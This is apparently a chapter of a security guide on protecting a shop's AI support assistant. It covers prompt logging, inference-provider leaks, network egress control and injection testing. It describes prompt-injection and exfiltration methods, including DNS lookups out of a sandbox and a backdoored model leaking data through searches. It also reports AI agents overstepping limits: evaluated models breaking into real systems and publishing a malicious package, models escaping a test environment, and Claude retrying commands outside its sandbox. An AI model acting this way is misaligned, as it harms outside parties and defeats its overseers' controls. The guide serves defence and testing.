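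Scanning the stored logs finds some of the real secrets that were missed. When a scan finds a working key, the shop should revoke it, correct the code that logged it and then delete the stored copies. The scanner's report should give the secret's location but not its value, which would otherwise be exposed again. Deletion has to cover backups and search indexes too, because a 30-day limit on keeping logs achieves little if a backup keeps the same logs for a year.

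### What investigators need

There is a serious case for keeping full records. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on AI applications are inevitable and that companies need comprehensive monitoring to detect and explain them. They want companies to keep the raw prompts, retrieved passages, tool outputs and the origin of each document for investigating prompt injection. Their position paper does not measure how many attacks these records would catch.

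With only the shop's named fields, an investigator can see that the assistant refunded a $400 coffee machine, but not which words led to the refund. Running the request again may not help, because a model can respond differently to the same context. Without the text, the shop might fix the wrong thing or fail to recognise the same attack in other tickets.

Often the text already exists elsewhere. The shop keeps its tickets in a ticket system with its own access rules, so the trace can store the ticket's number and a hash of its text instead of another copy. The investigator opens the original and uses the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. Zhang and colleagues also want records to include document identifiers and hashes of retrieved passages. If the author of a web page or product review has since deleted it, the investigator needs a stored copy.

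Keeping the full text of a small random sample of requests is a poor compromise. It helps developers improve the assistant's answers, but a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing any particular attack. Keeping the text whenever a policy check refuses a call is more useful, because attackers often fail before they succeed. But this misses the attack the shop most needs to understand, one that passes every check on the first attempt.

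The shop would do better to keep the named fields for a year and the redacted text of every request for seven days, with the text encrypted and open to only two or three people. If something looks wrong, one of them can preserve the relevant requests before the software deletes them. But the text will be gone if nobody notices an attack within those seven days, and a customer may take six weeks to report that someone else received the refund for her order. The shop would still have the order, the amount, the account that received the money and the number of the ticket that led to the refund.

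Some businesses should choose differently. A bank that often discovers fraud months later has good reason to keep text longer, and can probably afford to guard it. A small company whose engineers all share one login to its logs can't restrict access to the text, so it would be safer not recording it.

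## Choosing the companies that process the prompts

Even if a shop deletes its own traces after seven days, it still sends every ticket, address and courier's note to the company that runs the model. The shop doesn't control that company's logs, and other companies may handle this data on the way.

### Between the application and the model

Running a model to produce an answer is called *inference*. Up to four kinds of system may handle a request.

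| Link | What it does | Why developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Collects one company's model calls, often on that company's own servers | Controls spending and reuses earlier answers |
| Router | Forwards each request to one of many providers | Gives access to many models through one connection |
| Reseller | Sells access to a model that runs elsewhere | Charges less |
| Hosting provider | Runs the model | Saves the developer from buying the hardware |

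OpenRouter, a popular router, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). A request can pass through several routers before it reaches a model. Encryption protects the request between companies, but each company decrypts it to forward or answer it, so each can read and copy the whole prompt and the response.

Attackers have reason to target every service that handles a prompt. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed gateways that run LiteLLM, a widely used program, and the theft of credentials from AI systems. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the hosting provider Fireworks AI exposed some people's chats with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking service. Many of those people had probably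 never heard of Fireworks.

### Zero data retention

*Zero data retention* (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. Customers usually ask for it through a setting in their account or in each request. The prompt still has to be in the provider's memory while the model runs, so an intruder who copies requests as they arrive can steal it even if the provider keeps its promise.

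A provider that promises zero data retention (ZDR) mostly has to enforce that promise itself, because customers can't inspect its servers. A router can refuse to send a flagged request to any provider that hasn't promised ZDR, but it can't see what happens after the request arrives. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that OpenRouter has one setting that restricts requests to ZDR providers and another that excludes providers that may store data. The second setting allows storage by default. Opting out of training is weaker than either setting, because a provider can keep prompts for years without training a model on them.

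### The Dragos experiment

In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and canary tokens, including keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS). The keys worked but opened only empty accounts in which Dragos recorded every action.

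KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos put each secret in a single request, so any use of it identified the prompt, model, router and privacy setting. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes using the error messages that routers passed back and the systems that fetched an image named in the request. Several hundred routes included a system it could not identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Those tokens are untrusted content, and a customer who inspected only the application's own context would not see them.

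Attackers had stolen prompts from three hosting providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep access. The same attacker apparently broke into two of the providers.

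In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. Some keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed this. If Dragos is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests.

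Some resellers could read prompts without breaking in. They offered models on an open marketplace at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and kept the requests. They appeared to be individuals using home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Customers who avoided the marketplace could still have their prompts sent to these resellers, because one routing service had been forwarding some of its traffic there without telling them. Its operator has told Dragos that this has stopped.

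Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI lab opened the planted links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked for ZDR or no data collection. The same automated visitor appeared when Dragos used US hosting providers that resold the lab's models, so choosing a US host did not keep the links from the lab.

### What the experiment can establish

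The use of a planted key is strong evidence that the prompt leaked, but weaker evidence of which company leaked it, because several may have handled the request. Comparing prompts sent through different labs' models and different hosts helps narrow this down. If the same visitor appears with one lab's models, whichever host runs them, that suggests the lab leaked the prompts.

The experiment doesn't show how common leaks are across all providers, because Dragos tested widely used services rather than a random sample. Sending more prompts wouldn't fix this, since one breach can expose any number of them. If Dragos had sent ten times as many keys during the October thefts, it would have lost about 2,000 keys to the same breach.

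The number of breached providers may also be higher than three, because a thief who copies prompts for the customer records in them may never try the keys, and a careful one may recognise the keys as bait. An untriggered canary token is therefore poor evidence that the shop's customer addresses are safe.

When someone or something opens a link from a prompt, a leak can look worse than it is, because search features and security scanners open links automatically without anyone reading the prompt. Song (2026), a reporter for the Korean outlet Wikitree, described an email in which OpenRouter told customers that links sent to models from the Chinese company MiniMax had been opened 40 to 130 hours later. The delay means that some system had kept the links for days, whether a person or a program opened them.

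The flagged requests leaked at least as often as the rest, so the flag gave no visible protection at that lab. The difference between two-thirds and "more than half" doesn't show that flagging a prompt attracts attention, because the flagged prompts may have taken different routes.

### How the companies replied

OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each a provider's entry point for one model) and notified every customer who might be affected. Some endpoints lost the status only as a precaution, so not all of them had been caught leaking. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now building similar tests, checking whether providers forward requests to others, and requiring validation before it restores ZDR status.

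Neither company has named its three providers, and KBY Technologies points out that they may not be the same three. OpenRouter does link to incident notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together AI. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Together's notice. An AI coding agent at Together put a credential in a public repository. An intruder used it to download prompts that Together had collected while testing its software, along with five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Most of the prompts dated from four days in June and July.

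Dragos's original post did not name the Chinese lab that exposed data despite customers' opt-outs, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

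This explains the automatic visits, but one episode suggests that people saw the data too. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, and therefore concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, a security log containing full links would explain the episode equally well, and the visitors may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint.

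Even by its own account, MiniMax stored part of what customers had marked for zero retention. Links can also be secrets. If the shop's assistant handled a one-time link for confirming a refund, a scanner could open the link and use it up before the customer clicked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed, and to revoke any they found.

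Rašić argued that there was "no security breach" and that providers had simply broken their promises. That fits the resellers' logging, but not the thefts from three hosting providers, so a more honest provider would solve only the logging problem. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, recommends stopping secrets before they enter a prompt, which works against both. His employer, GitGuardian, sells software for this, but the advice is sound. A credential broker also keeps keys out of prompts, but not customers' addresses.

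### Choosing a route

| Route | Outside companies that can read the prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the company that runs the model | That company and any suppliers it shares data with | A breach or data-sharing agreement there |
| Router with a fixed list of providers | The router and the listed providers | Undisclosed forwarding |
| Router that chooses freely | The router and any provider it uses | The developer may not know who received the data |
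| Confidential computing | None, if the protection works | Flaws in the protected software |
| Self-hosting | None | The developer has to secure and maintain everything |

Dragos considers dealing directly with the service provider the option with the least exposure, and advises customers to avoid reseller marketplaces. A router is still useful if the shop wants to switch models or keep working when one provider fails. In that case, Dragos and Rašić both recommend choosing the providers by name. The developer should also check that the router returns an error when none of them is available, instead of sending the request elsewhere.

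Whether spreading requests over many providers adds risk depends on what the prompts contain. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, independently of the others. If ten providers share the shop's traffic equally, the chance of at least one breach is about 18%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the traffic, so the expected number of exposed addresses is the same as with one provider. But if every system prompt contains the same staff discount code, any breach reveals it, and the code is about nine times as likely to leak as with one provider.

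*Confidential computing* runs the model in a hardware-protected area that the server's operator can't look into, and customers can check which software is running there. This protects against a curious or dishonest host much better than a promise does, but a flaw in the software can still expose requests. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 8 November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models, and could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. Verifying the software would not have helped, because the flaw was in the genuine program. NEAR AI has since installed a fix on all its servers.

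A developer can avoid sending prompts to outside companies by running an open model on their own machine with a free program such as Ollama or llama.cpp. Ollama also has a cloud mode, which sends prompts off the machine. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. A self-hosting developer also has to find and install fixes for flaws like the one in SGLang.

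The shop's order records probably don't justify this, though a clinic's patient records might. The shop could sign a direct contract for requests that contain private data and use a router to find the cheapest provider for questions about public help pages. The two kinds of request need separate credentials and settings, or a mistake in the code could send an order record through the router.

### Evidence to ask for

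A provider can advertise zero retention and still keep data that the customer would expect it to delete. Before signing, a developer should ask:

- Which companies can receive a prompt, including when the usual provider is unavailable?
- Does zero retention cover security logs, test samples and rejected requests?
- Which employees and suppliers can open any prompts that the company does keep?
- How soon will the company report a theft, and will it identify the affected requests?
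- For confidential computing, how can customers verify the software, and how quickly does the company fix flaws in it?

A provider's answers are more useful in a contract than on a marketing page, because a contract gives the customer a remedy if they prove false. A contract that names every subcontractor would also make forwarding prompts to an undisclosed company a clear breach. An outside audit is much more useful if the auditors followed real requests through the system than if they only read the written policies.

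Providers can answer honestly and still be wrong because they may not know they have been breached, as happened with the three hosting providers. Developers can get independent evidence by planting canary tokens in their own requests and treating any use of one as an incident.

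## Restricting network access for model runtimes and connected tools

The shop can control which servers its own machines contact, though it can't control its model provider's servers. Setting rules for where outgoing network traffic (*egress*) may go is called egress control. Many companies have strict rules for incoming connections and loose ones for outgoing, because ordinary programs mostly contact servers their programmers chose. But an agent that can open web pages or run commands may try to contact any server suggested by text it reads.

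Restricting where data could go, known as egress control, was one of the two defences that stopped every leak in Rahman and Kim's tests. An injection can still make the model try to send a customer's address to an attacker's server, but the connection fails. Egress control doesn't prevent a wrongful refund. It also can't keep another person's address out of a reply, because replies have to leave the system.

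### Starting with no network

The safest starting point is a runtime with no network connection. Suppose the shop lets employees ask the assistant what share of parcels arrived late, and the model writes a short program to work it out. The program needs only the delivery records, so the application can put them in a file, run the program on an isolated machine and read the answer from another file. If an injection in a courier's note makes the program try to send the records elsewhere, the attempt fails because the machine has no network connection.

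Coding agents are harder to isolate because most projects depend on software from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex handles this in two phases. Setup scripts first download what the project needs. The system then removes the secrets the scripts used and starts the agent offline, before the model reads any untrusted text. But the setup phase has full internet access, so a malicious package could steal the secrets before the agent starts.

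### Adding an allowlist and a proxy

When a program does need the network, the developer can list the permitted destinations and refuse all others. A *proxy*, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, can enforce the list. It has to run outside the runtime, where code written by the model can't change its rules. If the shop's statistics program needed the courier's tracking service, a connection would proceed as follows:

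1. The program asks the proxy to connect to the tracking service. The operating system gives it no other route to the network.
2. The proxy checks the service's name against the allowlist.
3. The proxy looks up the numerical address for that name and refuses the connection if the address is inside the shop's own network.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked and passes the data along.
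5. The proxy records the decision, the destination and the program that asked.

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that works much like this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the allowlist starts empty, and by default Claude Code prompts the user when a command first needs a new site. A stricter setting blocks the site without prompting. That would suit the shop better, because nobody is there to answer at night and people approve such prompts too readily.

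In auto mode, the model instead lists the sites each command needs, and a classifier reviews the list along with the command. This reduces interruptions, but the boundary depends partly on a model's judgement. The strict setting turns this option off too.

The proxy can also act as a credential broker. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy inserts the key only in requests to sites the user has chosen. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this.

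### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a site, it normally looks up the site's numerical address through the *domain name system* (DNS). If the nearest name server doesn't have the address, the query eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore see lookups for names under it, and those names can contain stolen data. The data gets out even if a firewall blocks every connection to the attacker's site.

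On 16 March 2026, Phantom Labs published a report on AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that runs code written by agents. The researchers hid instructions in a data file and used name lookups to extract files from the tool's "Sandbox" mode, which still reported that network access was disabled. Infosecurity Magazine covered the report in *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. AWS called the behaviour intended and changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch.

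Unit 42, which had first reported the problem to AWS in November 2025, published similar research on 7 April. By then AWS had tightened Sandbox mode, according to Gebala, who develops a tool for auditing cloud accounts. He warned that the service's VPC mode, which connects the code to a customer's private network, still needed a DNS firewall. An expert quoted in March had advised customers to move sensitive work from Sandbox mode to VPC mode, but a customer who did only that could still have had the same leak.

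The simplest protection is to let only the proxy look up domain names, and only after it has checked the allowlist. If programs have to look up names themselves, a DNS firewall can limit them to approved domain names. AWS notes that programs can bypass its DNS firewall by sending lookups directly to another name server, though a network firewall can filter those lookups. AWS's *Network architecture* adds that a program can connect to an IP address without looking up a name. A runtime that can connect only to the proxy avoids both problems.

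### Internal addresses and cloud metadata

Some of the most sensitive destinations are inside the company. An internal administration page may accept requests without a password from any machine on the same network. Many cloud machines can also reach a *metadata service*, a local address from which programs can fetch information about the machine, often including temporary credentials. If the shop's assistant opened web addresses that customers sent, a dishonest customer could send an internal one and make the assistant a confused deputy.

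Checking names doesn't prevent this, because a domain's owner decides which IP address its name leads to. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to. It now refuses names that lead only to local addresses, including the metadata service's. It still connects to allowed names on a company's private network, because many developers need that access. AWS made a newer version of its metadata service the default in AgentCore in February 2026, during Unit 42's disclosure.

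An attacker who controls a domain can also change its IP address between the proxy's check and the connection. OpenAI says the check in Codex reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the connection isn't tied to the address Codex checked. Developers who expect hostile name servers should add a control at a lower level of the network, such as a firewall that blocks internal addresses regardless of the domain name the program used.

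### The boundary around the support assistant

The shop can give each part of its system a separate network rule.

| Part | May contact | What the network rule can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant software | The model provider and the shop's own tools | Which customers' data is in the context |
| Statistics program | Nothing | What the answer contains |
| Order lookup | The order database | Which orders it reads |
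| Help-page search | The shop's search index | Whether a page contains an injection |
| Payment broker | The payment company | Whether the shop owes the refund |
| Email tool | The email provider | Who receives the message |
| Log writer | The log store | Whether the text includes a secret |

If all seven parts shared one allowlist, an attacker who took over the help-page search could reach the order database and the email provider from there. With separate rules for each part, the attacker could reach only the search index. The parts have to run as separate processes or on separate machines, because a firewall generally can't tell which of two tools in the same process opened a connection.

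A hosted tool may have its own domain restrictions. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts lists of up to 100 domains to include or exclude. An agent can supply a list with each search, and an administrator can set an allowlist at the gateway. Only the administrator's list is a security control, because a prompt injection can influence any list the model writes.

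### Tools with their own connections

Isolating the model runtime doesn't stop the model from sending email, because the email tool connects to the email provider, which delivers the message from its own servers. The shop's firewall allows the same approved connection whether the recipient is a customer or a thief, so the tool itself has to check recipients.

Remote connectors have the same weakness. Suppose the courier offers an MCP server for tracking parcels. The shop can allow connections only to that server, but it can't control where the server sends the data next. If the server also has a function for fetching web pages, one entry on the allowlist gives the assistant access to much of the internet. A search tool that runs on the model provider's servers may not use the shop's network at all.

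Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude Code's built-in web tools and MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. This works for MCP servers on the same machine, but not for the connections that a remote MCP server makes.

Companies can choose which connectors, or MCP servers, their employees use. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a control that blocks a server if the configuration is malformed or unverifiable. When several levels of an organisation set policies, a server must satisfy all of them. GitHub warns against relying on a server's label, because users can rename servers. The Copilot app, its command-line version and the VS Code editor enforced these allowlists in August, but GitHub's announcement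 did not list its cloud agent as a supported product.

A tool call can also leak data without a prompt injection. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied Back-Reveal, an attack that relies on hidden malicious training in the model. When certain ordinary topics come up, the model reads stored information about the user and sends it out in what looks like a search request. The attacker's server then returns a relevant answer, which may contain subtle cues for the model to ask the user for more information.

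Zhang and Pei tested two common guards, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Both filtered the text returned by searches but did not inspect outgoing requests. Answers with subtle cues got past the guards 81–87% of the time. Catching every such answer would still not have prevented the first leak, because the data had already left in the request.

Zhang and Pei recommend limiting search tools to approved servers, checking what tool calls contain, and keeping tools that read private memory separate from those that can reach the network. They did not test these defences. They assumed that the agent could contact any server, so their experiment shows the weakness of filtering only incoming text but doesn't measure how well an allowlist would work. A shop that uses a major provider's model is less likely to be a victim than a developer who downloads a specialised model from a stranger.

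### What can pass through an allowlist

An allowlist limits which sites a program can contact, but a permitted site may let anyone open an account and upload files. An attacker could steal data by having the agent upload it to the attacker's account there. The model provider is the one outside destination the assistant must reach, and it may have this weakness too if it stores files for customers. The shop can reduce the risk by having the proxy accept only requests that use the shop's own account.

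Coding agents need access to many sites of this kind. For Codex's cloud version, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a ready-made list of about 70 domains for downloading software, including all of github.com, google.com and azure.com. PromptArmor says that data can still get out in several ways through the domains on this list, and that attacks researchers have already demonstrated still work. Anthropic also warned in an earlier version of its documentation that allowing github.com can let data out.

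Codex can limit requests to methods meant for reading, which blocks file uploads that an attacker could easily collect. A read request can still carry a key in its web address, but on a site such as GitHub the attacker usually can't see the addresses that other people request. This setting therefore works best with a list of allowed sites that attackers don't control.

GitHub's firewall for its Copilot cloud agent can restrict access to one folder of a site. A proxy that enforces such a rule has to see the full address, which encryption normally hides. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name supplied by the program and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts all traffic prevents this, but it can also read every password sent through it. AWS describes filtering by site name as only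 the first layer of a defence.

A permitted server can also redirect the program to another address, which the proxy should check as if it were a new request. The proxy can't do this if the permitted server fetches the other page itself, as Microsoft's preview service did in EchoLeak.

Limiting outgoing data helps protect large collections of data, but not keys. With a limit of one megabyte a day, a thief would need 20 days to copy 100,000 customer records of 200 characters each, which gives the shop time to notice. But a 40-character key fits easily in one small request, and 25,000 such keys could get out in a day without exceeding the limit.

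### Recording refusals

A refused connection can be the first sign of an injection. For each refusal, the shop should record the time, the tool, the session and the destination's name. It should leave out the rest of the web address, since it may contain stolen data.

When the firewall blocks a request from Copilot's cloud agent, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The developer will probably see the warning and can then correct the allowlist or investigate. In a public repository, however, anyone can read the warning, so a secret in the command could leak.

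In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally. Its network rules allow expected sites, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI agent examines the original request, the tool calls and any network refusals, then passes its analysis to the security team. Most refusals probably have harmless causes, such as a package that has moved to a new server. A request to an unfamiliar destination deserves attention first if it comes just after the assistant reads a stranger's ticket.

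### How current products compare

| Product | Default | What the restriction covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Off; once on, asks before contacting a new site | Shell commands and programs they start | Web tools, MCP servers and commands that the user excludes |
| Codex on a developer's machine | No network for commands | Commands and programs they start | Web search and connectors have separate controls |
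| Codex cloud | No internet after setup | The agent's work | Setup scripts have full access |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Off | Live browsing, web images, deep research and agent mode | Apps that a company enables; Codex |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | On, with a recommended allowlist | Programs that the agent starts through its shell | MCP servers and setup steps |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | Most restrictive options in the ready-made version | Code that the interpreter runs | Name lookups in VPC mode without a DNS firewall |

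A default of "no network" can become unrestricted access after one change. On a developer's machine, Codex has one setting that turns on the network and another that enforces the allowlist. If only the first is on, commands can contact any site. Similarly, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, it runs commands without the sandbox unless the user or company has set it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside, sometimes without asking the user, though a setting can disable these retries.

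Central settings can prevent such mistakes across a company. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that administrators could turn on the firewall for every repository and stop individual repositories from adding their own entries. By default, each repository still uses its own settings.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* offers a useful test for connected apps, which company administrators have to approve individually. An action that changes something is risky if an attacker might see the result. A note in a private file is therefore safer than a comment on a page that outsiders can read. The shop's email tool is among the riskier tools, because a dishonest customer sees every message sent to them.

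### A boundary that nobody had checked

An open connection can go unnoticed for months. In cybersecurity tests run with the evaluation company Irregular, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection until July.

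The models used their network access to break into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. No attacker had injected instructions. PyPI is also on OpenAI's preset allowlist for Codex, so an allowlist meant for downloading packages could have permitted the upload unless it also limited the agent to read-only requests.

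Investigating the incidents took far more work than checking the connection would have. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September, Anthropic said it believed that none of the four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

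Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its single layer of defence. The company's new rules for cybersecurity tests block all outside connections by default except to the model's own API, keep API keys outside the environment and require someone to verify the configuration before each test. Prompts should also include "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that there is no access, because if that claim is wrong, the model may treat real systems as part of the simulation.

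A developer can test a network restriction by trying to get past it from inside the runtime. The test should try an unlisted site, a numerical IP address, a DNS lookup and an internal address. It should also try one permitted site, because if that fails too, the test itself may be broken. The attempts have to come from the agent's own tools. Anthropic notes that commands typed by a user in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. A status message isn't sufficient evidence that the restriction works, since AWS's service reported that the network was disabled while data was leaving.

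These checks find wrong settings but not unknown flaws in the software. In a separate incident disclosed in July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A model that escaped this way would still have to get past any second barrier, such as a firewall on another machine. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

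### Weighing usefulness against protection

How much trouble these restrictions cause depends mainly on how many destinations the task needs. The shop's assistant always uses the same few services, so an allowlist would rarely block anything it needs. The main work is updating the list when the payment company or email provider changes its servers. If someone forgets, refunds or emails stop until an engineer corrects the entry. Customers will soon complain about that, whereas a list that is too broad may cause no visible trouble until someone steals data.

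Coding agents lose more functionality when network access is restricted. Many database programs can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to sites on the allowlist, because they don't use the proxy. Docker, a popular tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. A developer can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the developer's full access. Someone who runs into these problems every day may exclude more commands or turn the sandbox off. A slightly broader allowlist can therefore protect developers better than a strict one if they are more likely to keep using it.

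Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful for research. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, which may be out of date, and disables deep research and agent mode. OpenAI says the mode is not intended for everyone. It suits a lawyer working with confidential files better than someone planning a holiday. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for one chat, which is convenient, but they could easily do so when they need the protection.

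An agent that has to read the open web can't use a short allowlist. Codex searches a stored index by default, so reading a result doesn't contact the page's owner, though the page may still contain an injection. Live browsing is safer in a separate session with no private data or credentials. If the shop wanted its assistant to compare competitors' kettle prices, it could give that job to an agent that has no access to customer orders and can return only a product number and a price.

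## Testing whether the protections work

The protections described so far all depend on code and settings that could be wrong, so the shop should test them by attacking a copy of its assistant before customers use the real one. Some of these tests need no language model. Others measure how often a model follows an injection, and their results are easy to misread.

### A closed copy with fake secrets

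The copy should run the assistant's real code and settings, but with invented customers, the payment company's test mode and a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them. The keys should be fake but formatted like real ones, so that the filters treat them the same way. Each fake value should be unique so that a tester can trace it.

As in Anthropic's new rules for cybersecurity tests, the test system's only outside connection should be to the model provider, and someone should check this before the test starts. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acted against real people and organisations. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. The actions failed, and the institute knows of no harm. UK AISI described the evaluation as routine,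 so testers shouldn't assume that only unusual experiments can lead to such actions.

### Acceptance tests that assume the model is fooled

The first tests should replace the model with a short script that produces whatever output an attacker would want, such as a refund call for a stranger's order. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) reported that nothing left the company when six models were tested behind one boundary. A script is a harder test of a boundary than a model is, because a model that ignores an injection never tries to cross the boundary.

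An *acceptance test* is a check that a system has to pass before release. Each protection needs at least one.

| Protection | What the tester does | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Sends known injections and ordinary tickets | Misses and false alarms both stay under limits set beforehand |
| Policy check | Sends forbidden tool calls directly to it | No money moves and no data comes back, while permitted calls still work |
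| Labels on untrusted text | Has the script extract a stranger's order number from a ticket | The software refuses to email the order to the ticket's writer |
| Credential broker | Stores a fake payment key and requests its use at an unapproved address | The broker refuses, and the key is in neither the context nor the runtime |
| Output checks | Puts a canary token in the context and has the script repeat it in text and in an image address | The token never reaches the customer's browser |
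| Log redaction | Searches stored logs, error reports and backups for the token | The search finds nothing |
| Network rules | Tries refused destinations from the runtime and from each tool | Every attempt fails, while a permitted destination works |

The policy check should have the most test cases. Each forbidden call should have a permitted counterpart that differs in one value, such as refunds of $40.01 and $40.00 for the $40 kettle. Otherwise, a check that refused everything would pass every test. The tester should also change a call after an employee has approved it, and send two refunds for the same order at the same moment, since both could get through the check before the software records either. The payment company's test account shows whether money moved, which is stronger evidence than a refusal message, because faulty software could make the refund and then send the refusal.

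The tester should put a different canary token in each of these places: the system prompt, a help page, an order record and each program's environment variables. If a token from an environment variable turns up in a reply, the output filter has failed and a program has exposed a setting that the model should never see. The tester should also make the test payment service fail, to check what the error messages add to the log. It also helps to plant one token in a log to confirm that the search can find it.

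For the network tests, a server inside the closed copy can stand in for the attacker's and record anything that arrives, including name lookups.

Most of these tests give the same result each time, so one run per case is enough until the code or settings change. The test of simultaneous refunds needs many runs because its result depends on timing. A pass covers only the cases the tester thought of.

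### AgentDojo and its successors

Once the scripted tests pass, the tester can put the model back and measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on the tools and attacks as well as the model, so the shop needs its own test.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became a standard test. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, across four simulated environments: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 attack cases. In each case, the agent starts the ordinary task and encounters an injection in a tool result. Code then checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts.

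AgentDojo reports three figures:

- the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack
- the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the ordinary task, with no harmful side effects
- the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the ordinary tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

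*AgentDyn* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's tasks average only three steps, and it offers longer tasks with more tools. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for testing defences, counts 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases in AgentDyn. Researchers still use AgentDojo too. *SecPO* (2026) ran a fixed attack on all of AgentDojo's tasks and adaptive attacks on 80 combinations of task and goal.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repaired faults in AgentDojo and added more damaging goals, such as running a malicious program or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that its testers could often make an agent carry out the new goals.

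Contests among human attackers produce attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition that Gray Swan ran with support from UK AISI and several AI developers. The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

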